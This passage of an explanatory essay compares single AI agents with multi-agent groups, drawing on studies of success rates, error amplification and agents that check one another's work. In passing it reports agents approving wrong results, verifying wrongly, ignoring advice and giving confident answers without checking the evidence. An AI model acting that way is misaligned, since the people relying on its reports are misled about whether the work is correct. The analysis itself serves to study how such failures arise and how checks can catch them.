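Three-quarters of the trajectories had at least one failure. But single agents also stop early and approve wrong results, so these shares don't show how many failures come from using several agents. The collection also provides little evidence about clashes like the double booking, because the trajectories record conversations and tool calls, not agents changing a shared record at the same time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the trajectories for one kind of clash between simultaneous actions and found none, but this doesn't show that such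 clashes are rare in real use.

A later classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on communication and is meant to help developers detect problems early. It is based only on attempts that ended with a wrong answer, so it can't show how often groups of agents communicate just as badly and still succeed.

### When several agents do better than one

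Comparing groups with single agents requires giving both the same tools and a similar amount of computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, a mix of the two, and agents that worked separately. The table shows average success rates for three of the five setups.

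| Task | One agent | Group with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Agents that debated as equals did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all tasks and groups, the average effect of adding agents was close to zero.

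Groups of agents did much better than single agents on financial analysis because they could divide the work. One agent examined news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and could not cover them as broadly. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

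Most of Ana's errands are more like the wall, because each step depends on the one before it. Her agent can't message Ben before it has found a table, and it can't look for a table before it knows which evenings are free. Comparing hotels in five towns is closer to the financial analysis, because a separate agent can research each town without waiting for the others. A single agent should still make the booking.

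Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for an exact figure is weak. The statistical effect behind it became uncertain when they accounted for correlation between results from the same set of tasks. Contrary to this threshold, debate between agents slightly improved results on office tasks, where a single agent was already above 45%, and adding a coordinator worsened results on command-line work, where a single agent was below it. The models tested are also more than a year old. If the threshold still applies, the best current agents, which finish about six everyday tasks in ten, would gain little from extra agents on most errands.

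The study reports that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of extra work in the trajectories. The share of failed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The separate agents also had an unusually crude setup, in which the software joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

A coordinated group took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and Kim and colleagues expect that on a fixed budget, each agent has little room for its own reasoning once a group exceeds three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications, each one used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, although total use kept rising with every agent added. Building an application also offers far more work to divide than a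 dinner does.

### A second agent as a checker

People often add an agent to check another's work. If the first agent makes 100 errors and the checker catches 80% of the errors it can recognize, the number left depends on whether there are kinds of errors that neither agent can recognize.

| | After one checker | After a second checker of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| No blind spot, with independent checks | 20 errors left | 4 errors left |
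| Half the errors in a shared blind spot | 60 errors left | 52 errors left |

If the agents tend to miss the same errors, adding more checkers hardly helps, and their agreement makes the remaining errors look more trustworthy. Every checker will also reject some correct work. If the agent did 900 other errands correctly and one checker wrongly rejected 5% of them, Ana would have 45 false alarms to deal with.

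In Kim and colleagues' experiments, groups of agents that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where results were structured numbers that other agents could verify. When agents worked separately without checks, errors rose by 4.6%.

Using a model from another company may make errors more independent, but doesn't guarantee it. Most of the models in Google's test of easy questions failed the same spatial puzzle. Kim and colleagues tried mixed groups of models on web research. Mixed groups under a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than groups of only the stronger model. Mixed groups whose agents worked as equals did 2 points better, mainly because of their stronger member.

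Discussion between agents can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which one agent held a correct minority view until the others' criticism made it disappear. On another question, later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had any real evidence. A checker should therefore reach its own verdict before reading the first agent's reasoning.

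A poor check may be worse than none if people rely on it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate faults, found wrong verification in 9.1% of runs, and it was a strong sign that the task would fail. Agents can also ignore a good check. When agents consulted a stronger model on programming tasks in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), many of the failures involved an agent ignoring the input it received, though this was much less common in customer service. The harness should hold serious actions until the checker approves them.

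What the checker looks at probably matters more than which model it uses. It should check the booking itself, not the first agent's account of it. For simple comparisons, such as whether the dates in the booking and the calendar match, ordinary software is better because it isn't prone to a model's misreadings. But if Ben wrote "next Saturday" and meant the Saturday after this one, both agents may misread his message in the same way. The booking and the calendar would then match, and only Ben could tell that the date is wrong.
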